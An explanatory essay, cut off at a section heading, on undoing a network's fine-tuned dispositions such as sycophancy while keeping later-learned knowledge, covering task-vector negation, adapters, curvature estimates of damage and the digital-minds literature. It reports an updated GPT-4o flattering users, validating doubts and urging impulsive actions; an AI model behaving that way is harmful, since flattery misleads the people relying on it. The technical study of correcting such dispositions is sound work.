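# Undoing a neural network's fine-tuned dispositions while keeping what it has learned

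## What is to be undone and what is to be kept

A neural network is a program whose responses depend on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. Developers often fine-tune a working network, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for example to make it refuse dangerous requests or answer more warmly. Fine-tuning sometimes has unwanted effects, such as when a model trained to be warm starts flattering users. A developer who kept a copy of the earlier weights can restore them, but this also erases everything the network has learned since. Partial reversion aims to remove a disposition, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain manner across many topics, while keeping the knowledge that the network picked up later.

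Most of the experiments concern ordinary language models and image classifiers, but the question is sharper in writing about digital minds, software that might have experiences and a character of its own. Suppose somebody edits the character of such a mind, perhaps because the mind asked for the change or because an employer wanted more loyalty. The mind lives with its new character for two years, learns a trade and makes friends. Now it is to get its old character back, and it would like to keep what it gained in those two years.

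### Backups in the literature on digital minds

Writers on digital minds mostly take backups for granted and say much less about restoring one part of a mind. In *The Age of Em*, for example, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) imagines a world of "ems", software copies of particular human brains, and estimates that an em could afford to save an archive copy of itself at least every five subjective minutes. He also assumes that complex brains remain poorly understood, so nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond "a limited set of tweaks". Unless one of those tweaks happens to restore its old character, an em can recover that character only by restoring a whole old copy.

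Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes restoring emulated people to a saved state to keep their values fixed. Copies of an emulated person might change their values as their experiences diverge, so an organisation lets each copy work for a short period and then replaces it with a fresh copy of the same saved state. This keeps the values fixed by erasing the experience that might have changed them. The erasure is useful in one of Shulman's applications, where a team inspects another country for treaty violations and then reverts to its saved state, so it takes no secrets home. Where a job requires learning, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after the learning. That snapshot would also contain any changes the learning had made to the emulation's values, so somebody would have to test them again.

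Anders Sandberg, who surveyed the moral questions in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), described the same trade-off in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. He said an emulation might risk its life, be destroyed, and be restored from backup "minus the memories since last backup", which he called a partial death.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) assume much finer tools, expecting that electronic interventions could directly reprogram the goals and reward systems of digital minds. They warn that someone who fails to foresee the drawbacks of such a change may afterwards refuse to reverse it, because their new motives lead them to keep it. One safeguard they propose is to let an earlier saved state of the same mind observe the effects of a modification and approve or veto it. A veto is much less attractive if carrying it out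 erases everything the mind has learned since the modification, and they leave open whether it would.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives a concrete example of what is lost when a mind is restored from an earlier copy. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), an AI person named Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup. She has no direct memory of the missing months, so her friend Alaleh tells her about the main events, and she has to retake her knitting course. Later, the restored Shriya falls into an unrelenting depression and ends her life, hoping that a new copy from before the depression will find a happier way forward. This closely resembles undoing fine-tuning by returning a network to an earlier checkpoint, which removes the unwanted disposition along with everything the network has learned since.

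The AI company Anthropic has already committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly out of concern for their possible welfare. The essay *Model weight preservation* supports this precedent but questions whether stored weights directly help digital minds as much as they first seem to. Restoring archived weights would return an edited mind to its entire earlier state.

### Weights, checkpoints and adapters

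Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, define training as the repeated adjustment of a model's parameters to minimise a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model a single step goes roughly like this. The program takes a piece of text, the network assigns probabilities to the next word, and the loss is high if the actual next word got a low probability. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

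new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

During training, a network learns a fact about chemistry and a habit of politeness in the same way, through an enormous number of small changes to one shared set of weights. Nothing in the weights shows which changes came from which lesson.

Pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, uses a huge, general body of text. Fine-tuning follows, and can use examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward signal rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Afdideh and colleagues point out that people use "fine-tuning" to mean updating all the weights, updating some layers while others stay frozen, or training an adapter. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, note that fine-tuning typically shifts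 the weights only a little from where pre-training left them. This is one reason researchers hope to remove such changes by simple subtraction.

An adapter stores the changes from fine-tuning separately from the original weights. In LoRA, the common low-rank kind, the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. Detaching the adapter therefore restores the original matrix exactly. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 LoRA adapter consists of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original.

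Full rollback means loading an old checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment. If θ is the old weights, *c* is the change from the character edit, and *k* is the change from everything learned afterwards, then the present network is θ + *c* + *k*, and a rollback to θ discards both changes. The owner of an edited mind wants something that behaves like θ + *k*. This sum may not work, because training computed *k* for a network that already contained *c*.

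In April 2025, OpenAI fully rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, completed on April 25, had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. The next day it began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback also removed the update's candidate improvements in the use of memory and fresher data, a loss that was small after a few days in service but would be large after two years.

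A developer could also keep the present weights and train the old character back in. This risks catastrophic forgetting, in which further training wipes out what a network learned before. Or the developer could restore the old checkpoint and teach the lost material again, provided that somebody kept it. Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping it, though for a different purpose. For the most advanced AI systems, they would store the full state of each instance when it ends. Where that costs too much, they would store enough to reconstruct the end state exactly: the pre-trained model, the training data, the random seeds, and inputs such as users' keystrokes. They suggest spending about 0.1% of the system's running budget on this storage.

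### Three histories

How much anyone can undo depends heavily on how the disposition and the knowledge got into the network.

In **Case A**, the disposition came from one stage of training, the knowledge came from another, and somebody saved what each stage changed. The cleanest version is a pair of adapters trained separately on the same frozen weights, because neither training run influenced the other. Some developers of open models already publish records of this sort. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the release of a language model together with every training stage, checkpoint and piece of data behind it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release for a model of 16 billion weights, with a checkpoint from each major stage: pre-training, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, and then three kinds of fine-tuning, ending with reinforcement learning.

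In **case B**, the network gained its new knowledge after its disposition was changed. The later training started from the altered weights, and each small step corrected the altered network's mistakes, so the new knowledge may depend on the alteration. The records can be as complete as in case A, but checkpoints saved before and after each stage show only how far every weight moved, not whether the second change would be useful without the first. The edited mind from the beginning of this section is an example, since it learned its trade after the edit.

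In Case C, one training run teaches both the knowledge and the unwanted disposition. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on thousands of medical consultations that are all accurate and all fawning, so that the same sentences teach medicine and flattery. Saving checkpoints more often would not help much, because there may be no point in training when the network has learned one without the other. The GPT-4o update is probably closer to this case than to the others. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently, then combines them into a single updated model. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. If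 that is right, OpenAI had no separate flattery change to remove.

### Facts, skills and episodes

"Keeping one's memories" can mean keeping facts, skills or episodes, and Shriya's return shows how these differ. That she promised in July to lecture in China is a fact, and Alaleh can restore it in one sentence. Knitting is a skill, which Shriya has to practise again because hearing that she once had it does not help her fingers. The afternoon on which she made the promise is an episode, something she lived through. Alaleh can describe it, but Shriya then knows about it only as she might know about an afternoon in somebody else's life. Her reaction to news of the promise depends on her dispositions, and in Schwitzgebel's story the restored Shriya dreads the idea of the lectures.

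Experiments on partial reversion mostly deal with facts and skills, which researchers can score with exam questions, arithmetic problems or programming tasks. Memories of episodes are harder to test, because a present-day language model does not usually store its conversations in its weights. Chat products that remember their users tend to keep notes as text and feed them back to the model, a form of what Afdideh and colleagues call context injection. These notes survive any change to the weights, including a full rollback. A digital mind built this way could still read its notes after the reversion, but it would read them with its earlier character. If a mind kept its episodes in the weights, as brains presumably do, results on exam questions would be only indirect evidence about those memories.

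The line between disposition and knowledge is also less sharp than it sounds. A network trained for a long time to flatter people would learn many facts about which users enjoy praise, as well as a disposition to praise them whether or not they deserve it. Anyone who wants to restore its old character has to decide whether to keep those facts.

### Two numbers

An experiment on partial reversion should report how much of the disposition it removed and how much of the later knowledge it retained. Both need three measurements: on the old checkpoint, on the late model just before the attempt, and on the reverted model after it. With D for the rate at which the disposition shows and K for the score on the knowledge test:

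removed = (D late − D reverted) / (D late − D old)

retained = (K reverted − K old) / (K late − K old)

Suppose a model's old checkpoint agreed with users' false statements in 10 of 100 test conversations, and after a bad fine-tune the model agrees in 70. It has since been trained on a new tax code, and its score on a 100-question tax test has risen from 20 to 80. Several people try to repair the model.

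| Attempt | False agreement | Tax score | Disposition removed | Knowledge retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 80 | 0% | 100% |
| Full rollback | 10 | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| Weak edit | 64 | 80 | 10% | 100% |
| Heavy edit | 10 | 26 | 100% | 10% |
| Careful edit | 22 | 74 | 80% | 90% |
| Edit that breaks the network | 0 | 0 | 117% | −33% |

Judged by the disposition alone, the heavy edit is perfect, and it has destroyed nearly all the tax knowledge. Judged by knowledge alone, the weak edit is perfect and has achieved next to nothing. The broken network produces gibberish, and gibberish never agrees with anybody, so a researcher who looked only for false agreement would rank it first. Its 117% is a warning sign. Someone who wants an old character back is aiming at the old rate, which here is 10, and an overshoot misses that target too. (For toxic language or dangerous advice, where less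 is simply better, overshooting matters less.)

The old checkpoint's score belongs in the second formula for a similar reason. Many experiments report retention as the ratio of the score after the edit to the score before it. By that measure, the full rollback keeps 20/80, or 25%, of the tax knowledge, even though it keeps none of what the model learned from the new code. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would produce a ratio of about that size. Researchers also need at least one control task, such as translation, to test an ability that the edit was supposed to leave alone, because an edit can preserve the tax knowledge but damage an ability that nobody thought to test.

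The GPT-4o episode shows how easily a developer can leave out one of the two measurements (of the unwanted disposition and of what the model has learned). Before the launch, results on OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the deployment process included no test that tracked sycophancy. After the rollback, OpenAI reported that users again had a version with more balanced responses, but it gave no figure for what the model had lost in memory or fresher data.

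## When theory says a weight change can be subtracted cleanly

A developer who saved the weights before and after a fine-tune can subtract one set from the other. This gives the change that the fine-tune made, with one number for every weight. Researchers call this list of differences a task vector, even if the fine-tune taught a disposition rather than a task:

task vector = weights after fine-tuning − weights before fine-tuning

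Most methods of partial reversion add some multiple of a task vector to a network:

new weights = current weights + strength × task vector

An edit with negative strength is a negation, and it should weaken whatever the model learned from the fine-tune. Interpolation, merging, adapter removal and full rollback follow the same rule with other vectors and strengths. In the table, θ is again the old checkpoint, *c* is the character edit and *k* is everything learned afterwards. W is a frozen weight matrix, and BA is the product of an adapter's two thin matrices.

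| Edit | Start | Vector | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation of the character edit | θ + c + k | c | −1 | θ + k |
| Interpolation, halfway back to the old checkpoint | θ + c + k | c + k | −0.5 | θ + 0.5c + 0.5k |
| Full rollback | θ + c + k | c + k | −1 | θ |
| Merging | θ | c and k | λ₁ and λ₂ | θ + λ₁c + λ₂k |
| Removal of an adapter | W + BA | BA | −1 | W |

Interpolating between the old checkpoint and the present network shrinks *c* and *k* by the same factor, so it can be selective only if that shrinking affects some behaviours more than others. With both at 70%, a network might stop flattering people yet still answer nearly all its tax questions. Negation is meant to remove only *c*, but it requires a record of *c*.

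Published experiments usually use negation to move a model past its original weights, rather than back to them. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, write it as the original weights minus a multiple of the task vector, so the result lies on the opposite side of the original from the fine-tuned model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) used this to make image classifiers worse at a chosen task than they were before fine-tuning. That would overshoot if the goal were to restore a model's old character. Returning to the old level is trivial if the network has learned nothing since the edit, because θ + *c* − *c* is θ.

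Subtracting weight by weight also assumes that each weight does the same job in both networks. This can fail for networks trained from different random starts. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so the two networks may hold similar units in different orders. *Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) proves that fine-tuning from a shared start causes no such mismatch, except for a set of starting weights that has probability zero. The proof covers vision transformers trained with the AdamW optimiser, under some technical assumptions.

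### Why networks from one checkpoint can usually be averaged

Averaging the weights of two working networks can produce one that doesn't work. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) tests for this by measuring the error of mixtures along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average of the errors at its two ends. If both networks err on 10% of test images and the worst mixture errs on 10.2%, the barrier is practically zero and the networks are linearly mode connected. If the halfway mixture errs on 60%, the barrier is at least 50 points, and averaging destroys much of what both networks could do.

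Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint usually have a low loss barrier between them because fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so they tend to end up in the same low-loss region. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) explains that where the loss in such a region is bowl-shaped, averaging two networks' weights never gives a loss higher than the average of their two losses.

Crisostomi also relates task vectors to gradients, the lists of slopes that training follows downhill. If fine-tuning were a single step of gradient descent, the task vector would be the gradient at the original weights multiplied by minus the step size. Adding two such vectors would then equal one step of joint training on both tasks. The relation is only approximate because real fine-tuning takes many steps, and each step after the first uses slopes calculated at weights that have already changed. The relation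 also requires both vectors to start from the same weights, which they don't in case B, where the network gained its knowledge after the character edit.

A low barrier is less useful for reversion than for merging. Suppose a developer interpolates from the present network, which knows the new tax code, towards the old checkpoint, which does not. Without a barrier, performance doesn't collapse partway, but the tax score still declines to its old level. The network the developer wants, θ + *k*, does not lie on that line unless *c* and *k* point the same way.

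### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, formalised the property that lets people add and subtract task vectors independently. Each task *t* has a set of inputs D_t, such as photographs of cars, and a task vector τ_t. The sets must not overlap. A network f is weight-disentangled for these tasks if its output on an input x splits up as follows, for all strengths α in some range:

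f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + … + g_T(x; α_Tτ_T)

Each g_t is zero for inputs outside D_t, and g₀ is zero for inputs inside any of the sets. So only the car vector affects the network's output on a photograph of a car, no matter how many other vectors are added or subtracted. On an input that belongs to none of the tasks, the network behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

The ban on overlapping inputs is a serious obstacle for dispositions. A flattering network flatters people whether they ask about tax or poetry, so the inputs that trigger the disposition include those that draw on the knowledge. Under the definition above, a character edit that changes answers to tax questions at all counts as interference. The owner of an edited network needs a separation that the definition does not cover, in which *c* may change the tone of an answer about tax but not its content.

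Subtraction hardly depends on disentanglement in Case A, where the disposition and the knowledge came from separately recorded training. If a developer trained *c* and *k* separately from θ and then added both, subtracting *c* leaves θ + *k*, exactly the network that the knowledge training produced. Disentanglement does affect how well the network works while it carries both changes. It also matters when subtraction produces a network that nobody trained, for example when the original record of *c* is lost and someone subtracts a substitute.

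Earlier researchers had suspected that task arithmetic works because fine-tuned networks are nearly linear in their weights. Close to the original weights, any smooth network satisfies

f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + τ · ∇f(x; θ)

where ∇f(x; θ) lists how sensitive the output on input x is to each weight. The networks for which this holds exactly form the tangent space at θ. There, every task vector adds its own fixed amount to each output, and subtracting the vector takes away precisely that amount.

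Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this idea on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, and found that it could not be the whole explanation. They added eight task vectors to a small CLIP model, which then averaged 71.4% accuracy on the eight tasks. The linear approximation with the same vectors averaged only 57.1%, so the nonlinear part improved accuracy. The ordinary networks were still fairly disentangled. Near the original weights, a network carrying two task vectors seldom made different predictions from one carrying only the relevant vector. Disagreements became more common once the vectors' strengths exceeded 1.

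The linear version was still better at forgetting, so they tried fine-tuning it directly. Negation then reduced the small model's accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, with accuracy on the control task at about 61% in both cases. Pre-training seems to create disentanglement. When they fine-tuned eight networks from random starting weights, the networks averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but a merger of all eight scored 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

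### When the property holds, and how to train for it

In the linear approximation, a task vector τ doesn't affect the network's outputs on another task if τ · ∇f(x; θ) is zero for every input x of that task. This means that τ moves the weights only in a direction to which those outputs are insensitive. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that this happens if the network uses separate internal features for the two tasks. They concede that real tasks often share features, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

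Their remedy, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each layer's weight change to be perpendicular to one another and have length one. They argue that this also makes the weight changes for different tasks nearly perpendicular, which reduces interference. In a large CLIP model with only its attention layers fine-tuned, subtracting the weight change for an unwanted task lowered accuracy on that task to 14.7% with the penalty and 24.9% without it. Accuracy on the control task fell by about one point. OrthoReg also uses less memory and time than tangent-space training, which can double memory use and take two to three times as long.

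Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalise interference more directly. In a linearised network, adding a vector τ at strength α changes the outputs on another task by an average squared amount of

α² τᵀGτ

where G is a matrix built from the sensitivities ∇f on that other task's inputs. A developer can compute G once and hand it to whoever trains τ, without handing over any data. The full matrix is impossibly large: for a single layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights it would have about 280 trillion entries. The method therefore approximates each layer's part of G by a product of two small matrices, which for such a layer would be 4,096 by 4,096 each.

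A developer has to apply both methods while training the vector, so neither can clean up a character edit that is already in place. The curvature method also requires the developer to specify what to protect, and at the time of the edit they may not know that the model will learn tax law a year later. They could instead compute G from general text and hope that it covers enough of what the model will learn.

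How the two tasks relate also matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove for a one-layer transformer that negation can remove one task while preserving another if the two are unrelated or contradictory. They illustrate this with pairs of datasets in which a network classifies digits as odd or even and colour may indicate the answer. When colour indicated the answer in one dataset but was meaningless in the other, subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 50.3%, about chance, and accuracy on the other task fell by only 0.6 points. When the two datasets used opposite colour codes, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 5.0%. When both used the same code, subtracting the unwanted task's vector at any strength failed to improve the trade-off between forgetting one task and keeping the other. Even with that vector left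 out, the network scored 90.5% on the unwanted task, because the other dataset had taught it too.

Some character traits and occupations probably overlap in the same way. Suppose an employer edits a network to be warmer and then trains it as a nurse. The nursing training would teach warmth again, so subtracting the original edit would leave the warmth learned from nursing.

### What subtraction costs after later learning

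A single weight can show the problem with case B. Suppose a network answers tax questions best when a certain weight is 5. That weight is 2 in the old checkpoint, and the character edit raises it by 1.

In case A, a developer trains the tax knowledge separately from the old checkpoint and gets a change of +3. With both changes in place the weight is 6, which is 1 too high, and subtracting the character edit corrects it to 5. In case B, the tax training starts from the edited weight of 3 and adds only 2. Subtracting the character edit now leaves the weight at 4, which is 1 too low, because the tax training had compensated for the edit and the subtraction doesn't remove that compensation. This happens even in a perfectly linear network, so tangent-space training does not by itself prevent it.

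The same dependence appears in the mathematics of two successive training steps. Let g_A be the slopes of the loss for the character edit, g_B the slopes for the tax training, and η the step size. The tax step starts from weights that the character step has already moved, so it uses the slopes

g_B(θ − ηg_A) ≈ g_B(θ) − ηH_B g_A

Here H_B is the curvature matrix of the tax loss, which describes how the loss's slopes change as the weights move. Subtracting the character step later leaves a residue of η²H_B g_A in the tax step, which would not be there if the character step had never happened. In real training, every later step contains such residues. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) counts the residues involved in removing a single training example, and finds that computing each one takes at least as much computation as a gradient. If training uses one example per step, removing them all takes as much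 computation as training the network again.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured how soon such interactions matter in nine language models with between 82 million and 7 billion weights. At every model size, they could predict how one small weight change would affect the loss from the slope of the loss alone. Pairs of updates were much less predictable. In more than a third of the combinations of model and task pair, the order of the two updates began to make a substantial difference at update sizes where each update alone was still predictable. The size at which order began to matter varied about a thousandfold between combinations. A developer who has checked that *c* and *k* each behave predictably therefore cannot assume that *k* will work without *c*. *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026) uses the same interaction between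 updates to choose the order in which a model should learn several datasets.

After long training on the new knowledge, the network should sit near a minimum of the knowledge loss. The slope there is about zero, so curvature determines the damage. If w is the present weights and d the change to be subtracted, a Taylor expansion gives

L(w − d) − L(w) ≈ ½ dᵀHd

where H is the curvature matrix of the knowledge loss at w. Researchers on catastrophic forgetting use the same expression for the damage that new training does to old knowledge. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) bases a bound on forgetting on it, and *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) adds that the neglected part grows with the cube of the distance moved.

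Take a network with two weights, and let H be diagonal with entries 10 and 0.1. The knowledge loss rises steeply if the first weight moves and hardly at all if the second does. Consider two character edits of equal length:

- d = (0.1, 1) costs ½ × (10 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 1²) = 0.1
- d = (1, 0.1) costs ½ × (10 × 1² + 0.1 × 0.1²) ≈ 5

If the loss is cross-entropy, as is usual for language models, a rise of 0.1 lowers the probability of the correct next word by about 10% on a typical word. A rise of 5 divides it by about 150, and little of the knowledge would remain. So the size of a character edit does not reliably predict how much knowledge would be lost by removing it.

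The angle between *c* and *k* is no better at predicting whether the edit can be subtracted cleanly. Zeng and colleagues can bound the side effects of negation when task vectors are nearly perpendicular, but only for vectors that all start from the same original weights. In the example, a later change of (−0.1, 1) is perpendicular to the edit (1, 0.1), yet removing the edit still raises the loss by 5, because *k* drops out of the formula once training has reached the minimum.

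A developer can also subtract only a fraction *s* of the edit. The cost then becomes

½ (sd)ᵀH(sd) = s² × ½ dᵀHd

while the disposition, to a first approximation, weakens in proportion to *s*. Removing half of the edit (1, 0.1) costs about 1.25 instead of 5. The first tenth costs 1% of the total and the last tenth 19%, although each should weaken the disposition by the same amount. This favours stopping early if some of the unwanted character is tolerable.

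Measurements on image classifiers come close to this rule. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), subtracting a full task vector taken from another model lowered accuracy by 35.2 points on the target task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on two control tasks. Subtracting half of it lowered target accuracy by 23.0 points and control accuracy by 1.0 and 1.7 points, so the control losses were about a quarter as large. However, the target was an ability rather than a disposition, and the controls were old abilities rather than ones learned after the target.

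Subtracting the recorded edit may also not be the least damaging way to weaken a disposition. Suppose that in the two-weight network the disposition falls by one unit for every unit taken off either weight. Subtracting the recorded edit (1, 0.1) lowers it by 1.1 and does about 5 units of damage to what the network has learned. Subtracting (0, 1.1) lowers it by the same amount and does only 0.06 units of damage. But the second edit leaves the first weight, where most of the character change took place, unchanged. It compensates for the old edit without undoing it, and the resulting character may differ from the original in ways nobody measured.

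The formula also suggests ending training in a flat region, where the entries of H are small, because later subtractions should then do less damage. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested a training method meant to reach such regions. At each step, it nudges the weights in the direction that makes the loss worse, then uses the slopes there to update the original weights. A model with about a billion weights, trained this way late in its training, forgot 31% less after a later fine-tune on mathematics, but did no better after a fine-tune on music. The damage in these experiments came from new training and from rounding the weights, so the benefit for subtraction may not be the same.

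### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic formula assumes a small weight change. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* states that for larger changes the approximation "can be arbitrarily bad". When Watts and colleagues compared the formula's estimates with the actual damage in models with 60 million weights, the formula usually overestimated the damage. It was accurate after fine-tuning at low learning rates and less accurate as the rate increased. This is mildly encouraging, because it made the formula a rough upper limit on the damage. But their weight changes came from fine-tuning on computer code, and subtracting an edit that later training has compensated for might behave differently.

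It also assumes that training on the knowledge has finished. If training stopped early, the slope g is not zero, and the loss changes by a further −gᵀd, which can increase or reduce the harm from the subtraction. The curvature matrix H is also specific to one loss on one set of data, so an edit that barely raises the loss on tax law may raise the loss on translation much more.

Even an accurate prediction of the loss may not predict behaviour. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) compares two edits to robot policies, networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Adding task vectors raised the loss less than subtracting one did. Yet in tests of the robots' performance, only subtraction ever removed the target skill while sparing the control skill, and it did so in two of five pairs of skills.

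The assumption that the disposition weakens in proportion to *s* is also a first approximation. A model might keep flattering people until most of the edit has been subtracted and then stop abruptly, in which case a small subtraction would do little damage but would not reduce the flattery.

### Detaching an adapter

If the character edit is a LoRA adapter, the product BA is the record of *c*. Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, write the adapted weight matrix as W + BA, so for an input x the layer computes

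(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

To detach the adapter, the software stops adding B(Ax), which leaves the frozen W. If a developer has merged the adapter and stored only the sum W + BA, subtracting BA recovers W only up to rounding error.

The subtraction must use the product BA because, as Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko note, different pairs of B and A can give the same product. For example, with single numbers in place of matrices, 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 are the same adapter, but averaging their factors gives 4 × 2 = 8 instead of 6.

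If two adapters come from separate training runs on the same frozen W, detaching one leaves W plus the other, which is the network that one of those runs produced. The adapters also have to work together while both are attached. Xu and colleagues prove that a weighted combination of such adapters can classify every task's training examples correctly, but only for linear classifiers and examples that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

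This guarantee no longer holds once the network has been trained further with the adapter active. For example, a developer might unfreeze the original matrix and change it by K, so that the layer becomes W + K + BA. Detaching the adapter then gives W + K, but K was trained to work alongside BA. If the network was near a minimum of the knowledge loss, detaching the adapter raises that loss by about ½dᵀHd, as before, where d now contains the entries of BA. This increase can be large even though BA has low rank, because low rank limits only how many independent directions the adapter uses in each matrix, and one steep direction is enough to do great damage.

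The developer could also freeze both W and the character adapter and train a second adapter. Detaching the character adapter then leaves W + B₂A₂, but the second adapter was trained with the character adapter present and may depend on it. This can happen even if the two adapters are in different layers. Suppose the character adapter changes the first layer, and later training adds a change K to the second. During training, K received (W + BA)x. After the character adapter is detached, K receives only Wx, so its output loses the term KBAx, which may have carried some of the knowledge.

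The most awkward case is continued training of the same adapter. If B grows by δB and A by δA, the adapter now contains both the character edit and the later knowledge, and detaching it amounts to a full rollback. Subtracting a saved copy of the early adapter leaves

(B + δB)(A + δA) − BA = BδA + δB A + δB δA

The first two terms still depend on the old B and A, so the remaining knowledge is partly expressed in terms of the removed character edit. The frozen W is unchanged and contains none of that knowledge.

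## Experiments that subtract or average weight changes

The first experiments on negation, from 2022, removed abilities and an unwanted behaviour that models had learned in pre-training. To remove abilities, *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* used CLIP image classifiers and eight target tasks, including recognising car models, textures, traffic signs and satellite photographs. For each task, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the task vector from the pre-trained weights, choosing the multiple on held-out data. Their control task was ImageNet, a broad test of object recognition. The table gives accuracy for the largest classifier, ViT-L/14.

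| Model | Eight target tasks (average) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector applied | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to give worse answers, removed the most accuracy on the target tasks, but also most of the accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. A random vector, with each layer the same size as the matching layer of the task vector, lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same 2.6 points, but lowered accuracy on the target tasks by only 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector. Any change of that size may therefore do roughly the same damage to ImageNet accuracy, while the damage to the target tasks depends on the direction of the change. Negation also worked better in larger models. The two smaller classifiers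 lost 24.3 and 33.9 points on the target tasks, with a similar loss on ImageNet.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on highly toxic online comments raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change from the original model instead lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 16.4 to 16.9 on Wikipedia articles, so the probability of a typical next word fell by about 3%. Fine-tuning on harmless comments did worse on both measures, with 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2. Gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs but raised perplexity above ten billion, which shows that a broken network can score perfectly on a test of the disposition.

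ImageNet and Wikipedia both test what the models had learned in pre-training. The models learned nothing new after acquiring the toxic habit, so these results don't show what would happen to skills a network learned after its dispositions changed, if that change were undone.

### The price of the last few points

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* measured the side effects of different subtraction strengths on newer image classifiers. Its method records how fine-tuning changed the similarity between a set of images and a set of text labels, and reverses the sign of that change. It then solves for a change to the target model's last layer that produces the reversed shift, instead of subtracting weights directly. The recorded change can therefore come from a different model.

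As the previous section described, such an edit at half strength achieved about two thirds of the full edit's forgetting but did only about a quarter of its damage to the two controls, ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a test with small photographs of 100 kinds of object). Beyond full strength, accuracy on the target and the controls fell together. The last eight points of erasure lowered control accuracy by 25 points.

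Each point of accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 brought about 23 points of forgetting in the first half of the edit and about 3.5 in the second. Near complete erasure, each point of control accuracy lost brought about a third of a point of forgetting. Removing every trace of a disposition requires this last stretch of the edit, but someone who only wants the old character back can stop when the disposition returns to its old rate, and may never need to go that far.

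The same experiments give a reason to distrust a single control task. When the record came from the model itself, the researchers could compare three ways of removing the unwanted task, all at full strength:

| Edit | Target accuracy removed | Lost on CIFAR-100 | Lost on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weight subtraction | 30.1 points | 13.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Change to the last layer | 36.3 points | 2.7 points | 4.2 points |
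| Trained adapter | 31.9 points | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

On ImageNet, the only control in the 2022 CLIP experiments, plain subtraction appears to reduce accuracy only slightly and clearly does better than the change to the last layer. On CIFAR-100, it is by far the worst of the three methods. A weaker subtraction would have reduced accuracy less, but a developer who tested only ImageNet would have had no reason to weaken it.

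### Keeping facts from the same fine-tune

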